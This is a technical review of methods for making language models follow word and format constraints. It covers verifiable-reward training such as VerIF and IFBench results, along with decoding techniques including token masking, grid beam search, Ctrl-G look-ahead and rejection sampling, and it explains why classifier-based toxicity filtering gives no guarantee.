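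To test whether they needed both the programs and the judge model, Peng and colleagues first used each to pick the better of two answers. When the worse answer broke only hard constraints, the programs identified it 60.6% of the time and the judge model 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, the programs identified it 13.2% of the time and the judge model 48.1%. The judge model was especially poor at checking keywords and length.

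They then trained the pre-DPO version of Tülu 3 8B on about 22,000 instructions with different kinds of reward. Multi-IF tests constraints over several turns of a conversation, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraint types.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| VerIF | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
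| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| Programs for hard constraints only | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| VerIF with a weaker judge | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71.0% |

Combining program checks with the judge gave the best overall results. With program checks alone, the CFBench score fell below that of the untrained model, which may be another sign that models favour what the reward measures. But about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so this version also had far fewer constraints to learn from. Using the judge alone worked surprisingly well given its poor accuracy on hard constraints, perhaps because its errors partly cancelled out over many answers.

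VerIF raised Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0, and Peng and colleagues conclude that it doesn't harm general abilities. This gain isn't strong evidence that VerIF avoids the losses seen with IF-RLVR, because the two methods started from different versions of Tülu. VerIF started from the version before DPO, which gave much weaker answers and had more room to improve. The other model Peng and colleagues trained, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval.

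The judge also requires a lot of computation. It ran on eight graphics processors and took about 80% of the time in each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a smaller judge on QwQ-32B's decisions. This judge needed only one processor, and the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval.

### IFBench scores in 2026

Training on constraints that a program can check is now a normal stage of building a language model. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes 14,000 prompts with constraints that Python code can verify.

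Scores on IFBench have risen well above those of 2025. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which developed the benchmark, listed scores of 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was near the top of a broader index of ability.

Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, told Ai2 that new leading models don't always do well on IFBench, partly because most developers focus on coding and tool use, which do little to improve constraint following. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that, if high scores come partly from prioritising the constraint over the request, some models may also score lower because they give more weight to answering the request.

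Ai2 wrote in May that IFBench was still hard enough to tell models apart. On June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its main index because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. The top score has hardly changed since. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page still listed Grok 4.3 first, at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each.

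Even the best model therefore fails about one prompt in six. The overall scores don't show which constraints cause these failures, but in the tests by Goldstein and colleagues, no model scored above 0.85 on constraints that apply to a whole text. IFBench also doesn't measure answer quality, so a score of 83% doesn't mean that 83% of the answers would satisfy a user.

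## Enforcing word constraints during decoding

Training makes violations rarer, but for some uses, such as a notice that must contain a legal phrase, even one violation is unacceptable. To rule violations out, a program has to intervene while the model writes or check the text before anyone sees it.

### Why prompts and training give no guarantee

No matter how a developer prompts or trains a model, its softmax gives every token some probability, including the tokens in banned words. If the chance of a violation is 1 in 10,000 at each token, the chance of at least one in a 1,000-token text is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Even if the chance were one in a million per token, about 1 in 1,000 such texts would contain a violation. The model can also omit a required word, because it can always end the text before the word appears.

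Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that this applies to PPO and DPO as well as to supervised fine-tuning. They define the ideal result as

g(y) ∝ a(y) · b(y),

where a(y) is the original model's probability for the text y, and b(y) is 1 if the text keeps the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Among texts that keep the rule, g preserves the model's preferences. If the model finds it 100 times as likely that potatoes were first grown in South America as in Africa, that ratio stays the same. A method can therefore fall short by letting violations through or by distorting the choice among permitted texts.

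### Token masking

Token masking, the simplest form of constrained decoding, repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token.
2. A program finds the tokens that would break the rule if they came next.
3. The program sets their probabilities to zero and divides the others by their sum, Z.
4. It draws the next token from the result.

Checking every token can be slow, since many vocabularies exceed 100,000 tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws a token first and checks only that one. If the token breaks the rule, the method excludes it and draws again. This gives the same probabilities as masking and usually takes far fewer checks.

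A bigger difficulty is that many token sequences can spell the same word, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains. "Solar" might be one token or "sol" followed by "ar", and a five-letter word can be split in up to 16 ways. OpenAI lets developers give individual tokens a bias as low as −100 on some models, but warns that the word can still appear with other capitalization or as a sequence of other tokens. Blocking the pieces would affect other words that contain them, such as "solution". A more reliable program checks the letters that the tokens spell out. It also needs a rule for inflected forms. Masking whole word stems is one option, but it also blocked harmless words in the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues.

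Masking is poorly suited to required words because no single token breaks the rule until the text ends. If the required word is "solar", a program can block the end-of-text token until the word appears, but this doesn't steer the model toward writing it. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, note that the text may reach its length limit before the word appears. Forcing the words in at the end also works badly. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". A masking tool attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, producing "heavily secured.in the park".

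### How masking distorts the choice

Suppose a sentence opens with A (probability 0.9) or B (0.1). The forbidden word follows A with probability 0.99 and never follows B.

| Opening | Original probability | Chance of keeping the rule | Product | Probability given the rule | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

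Masking doesn't change the first choice, because A breaks no rule. It then blocks the forbidden word, so the model has to choose among continuations that together had a probability of only 1%. As a result, texts that made up 0.9% of the original output now make up 90%.

In Kim and colleagues' example, the word "malaria" is banned. The ideal distribution would make the model less likely to open with mosquitoes and the risk they carry, whereas masking only blocks the word when it is about to appear. Lipkin and colleagues describe a worse case, in which no word may exceed five letters and the model has written "a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every earlier choice was permitted, but no good continuation is left. A very low Z is a sign of such a dead end.

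The correct calculation, which FUDGE approximates, multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the finished text will follow the rule if that token is chosen. Masking replaces that chance with 1 or 0. Computing the chance exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

### Searching several drafts at once

Early methods avoided this calculation by developing several drafts in parallel. Ordinary beam search keeps the most probable unfinished drafts at each step, which tends to eliminate those that contain an unusual required word. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) introduced grid beam search, which groups drafts by the number of required tokens they have used so far and compares them only within their group. Ten one-token words require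 11 groups, compared with 1,024 if every combination of words had its own group.

*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) shows that the shortcut favours using common required words first and leaving the hard ones until the end. Suppose "dog" and "frisbee" are required, with average probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. One draft contains "dog" and has a probability of 0.001, and another contains "frisbee" and has a probability of 0.0001. Grid beam search ranks the first higher, although it still has to fit in the rarer word. Papay and Klinger multiply each draft's probability by the average probabilities of its missing words. That gives 0.0000001 for the first draft and 0.000001 for the second, reversing the ranking. In their experiments, this correction removed the bias and led to more probable texts.

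*NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) handles more complicated rules, such as "snow or snowing, and not ice", and penalises drafts that violate them. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (2021) also estimates whether a draft's likely continuation will satisfy the remaining requirements. On CommonGen, 98.8% of its sentences included all the concepts, so even a good search can miss a required word.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

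Zhang and colleagues' method, Ctrl-G, uses a hidden Markov model (HMM) to estimate the chance that the finished text will follow the rule. An HMM generates text by moving among a fixed set of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. Because only the current state affects what comes later, a program can work backwards from the end of the text to compute the total probability of all the HMM's continuations that follow the rule.

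The rule is a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads tokens in order and tracks how much of the constraint they have met. The automaton for the phrase "gets cold" has three states: nothing matched yet, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. Another automaton can accept any of several forms of a word, such as "snow", "snowing" and "snowy".

Suppose every token in a simple HMM is "solar" with probability 0.01. With 20 tokens left after the current one, the chance that the word still appears is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Writing "solar" now is certain to satisfy the rule, so its odds against any other token rise by a factor of about 5.5. With five tokens left, the factor is about 20. At the last position, every other token gets probability zero. A real HMM also takes context into account, so the increase is larger where the word fits.

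Ctrl-G gives zero probability to any token after which the rule can't be met within the length limit, so it can guarantee that the output follows the rule even though the HMM only roughly imitates the language model. A poor HMM makes the text worse but doesn't cause violations. FUDGE, whose classifier doesn't guarantee this, included all the concepts in only 47% of CommonGen sentences.

The HMM needs training only once for each language model, and a new rule needs only a new automaton. For TULU2-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues trained an HMM on five million sampled texts. Despite its simple structure, this HMM had about two billion parameters. Long word lists also take a lot of computation, because an automaton that records which of k words have appeared can need 2ᵏ states.

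### Ctrl-G compared with prompted GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on 800 story passages. The model had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, and most tasks also required one to three key phrases, a length within a given range, or both. Human raters, who didn't know the constraints, scored quality from 1 to 5.

| Model | Continuation: constraints met | Continuation: quality | Insertion: constraints met | Insertion: quality |
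|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B | 23% | 3.83 | 12% | 2.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 4.38 | 29% | 2.27 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 4.40 | 36% | 3.44 |
| TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 100% | 4.08 | 100% | 3.67 |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations, but Ctrl-G satisfied every constraint and was slightly better at filling gaps. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned Ctrl-G's base model on 3,000 examples of continuing stories, so the quality scores reflect that training as well as the decoding. The 100% success rate on constraints follows from the decoding method, not the fine-tuning.

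The comparison also disadvantaged GPT-4 unnecessarily. Every system produced 128 texts for each task, and the researchers kept the most probable one. They could have first used a program to discard GPT-4's texts that had the wrong phrases or length. If each text had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 128 would almost certainly pass. Failures tend to recur on the same prompts, so the gain would be smaller, but GPT-4 with a checker would probably have done much better than 57%. Newer models also follow such instructions more reliably.

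### Look-ahead methods since 2025

Later work has mainly improved text quality and speed. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) replaces the standard HMM with a better look-ahead model. On CommonGen with GPT-2 Large, both methods included every concept, but the new one raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, from 0.290 to 0.321. Ctrl-G had already reached 0.315 with a larger HMM, so the improvement over it was small.

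Dang and colleagues combine look-ahead with sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several drafts and repeatedly replaces poor ones with copies of promising ones. In the A and B example, 100 drafts would start as about 90 with A and 10 with B. At the next step, each A draft gets a weight of 0.01 and each B draft a weight of 1, so A's share falls to 0.9 / 10.9, or the correct 8%. With only four drafts, there is a 66% chance that all of them start with A, and reweighting then cannot bring B back. Look-ahead helps because it favours B from the start.

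The simpler method masks every token that can't lead to a valid text within the length limit. When the model wrote function calls in JSON, this raised the share of valid outputs from 95% to 100%. It slowed Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 1.10, compared with 1.08 for ordinary masking. Adding a hidden Markov model (HMM) slowed generation by a factor of 3 to 10, depending on the HMM's size. With a single draft, database queries were slightly less accurate with the HMM than with masking (56.2% versus 59.8%), but with eight drafts they were more accurate (69.1% versus 67.2%).

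Researchers have also extended these ideas to other settings. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses nondeterministic automata, which can describe some rules with far fewer states than deterministic ones. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applies automata to models that predict many positions at once. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G to steer a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. This could help when the reward depends on rules that the model almost never follows unaided.

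### Checking the finished text and trying again

Rejection sampling, in which the model generates whole texts until one satisfies the constraint, samples exactly from the ideal distribution g. In the A and B example, 10.9% of texts satisfy the constraint, and 8% of those begin with A.

If a draft passes with probability p, it takes 1/p drafts on average to get one that passes. When Kim and colleagues had the base model Gemma-2B write 30-token texts that had to contain "amazing", only 0.23% did, or one in 435. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of attempts needed has no upper limit. A real application has to set one, and at this rate 1,000 attempts would still all fail 10% of the time (0.9977¹⁰⁰⁰). The system can therefore guarantee that any text it returns meets the constraint, but not that it will return a text.

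Prompting and training can greatly reduce the number of drafts needed for each accepted text. Asking for "amazing" in the prompt raised the pass rate but made the texts more alike, and the word tended to appear near the beginning. The overlap in four-word sequences between texts was 0.193, compared with 0.057 for the ideal distribution. Kim and colleagues then trained the model towards g, using the prompt only to produce enough successful texts at the start. The pass rate rose to 41.6%, or one in 2.4, with an overlap of 0.067. Training used about 800,000 sampled texts, but each accepted text then takes about 433 fewer drafts, so training reduces the total amount of sampling after roughly 1,850 accepted texts. This doesn't count the computation needed to update the weights.

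| Method | Does it guarantee the rule? | Choice among permitted texts | Cost of generation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting or fine-tuning | No | Can change | Little or nothing extra | Text input, or training |
| Token masking | Yes for forbidden words, not always for required ones | Distorted | Slightly slower | Next-token probabilities |
| Ctrl-G | Yes, within a length limit | Roughly preserved | Considerably slower | Next-token probabilities and many sampled texts |
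| Checking and retrying | Yes, if it returns a text | Preserved exactly | 1/p drafts | Text output |

The choice of method often depends on what access the developer has to the model. In 2025, Microsoft listed token biases and token probabilities as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes an option that restricts output for external tools to a grammar the developer supplies, but it is intended for code and custom formats. Checking the finished text works with any model and any rule that a program can test. However, the user can't see the text while the model is writing it. If a word is missing, telling the model which one to add usually works better than starting again.

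### Why toxicity has no such guarantee

All these guarantees depend on an exact test of the rule. A program can check with certainty whether a text contains "solar", but for toxicity it has to rely on a classifier. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still produce undesirable text when the filter is wrong. In a second experiment, they required stories to end on a positive note, defined as a score above 0.98 from a sentiment classifier. Every accepted ending met that threshold, but a reader might not find them all positive.

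Suppose 2% of a model's drafts are toxic and a classifier catches 90% of them without rejecting any harmless text. About 0.2% of accepted texts are then toxic, so a prompt with 25 accepted continuations has about a 5% chance of including at least one toxic continuation. Retrying doesn't remove these texts, because the classifier has already accepted them. A stricter threshold would catch more toxic text but also reject more harmless text, and Welbl and colleagues found that such errors affect text by and about minorities most.

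Zhang and colleagues suggest using Ctrl-G to detoxify output by forbidding a list of bad words. This would guarantee that the listed words never appear, but the model could still form insults from permitted words, which is why Gehman and colleagues' ban on profanity had so little effect.
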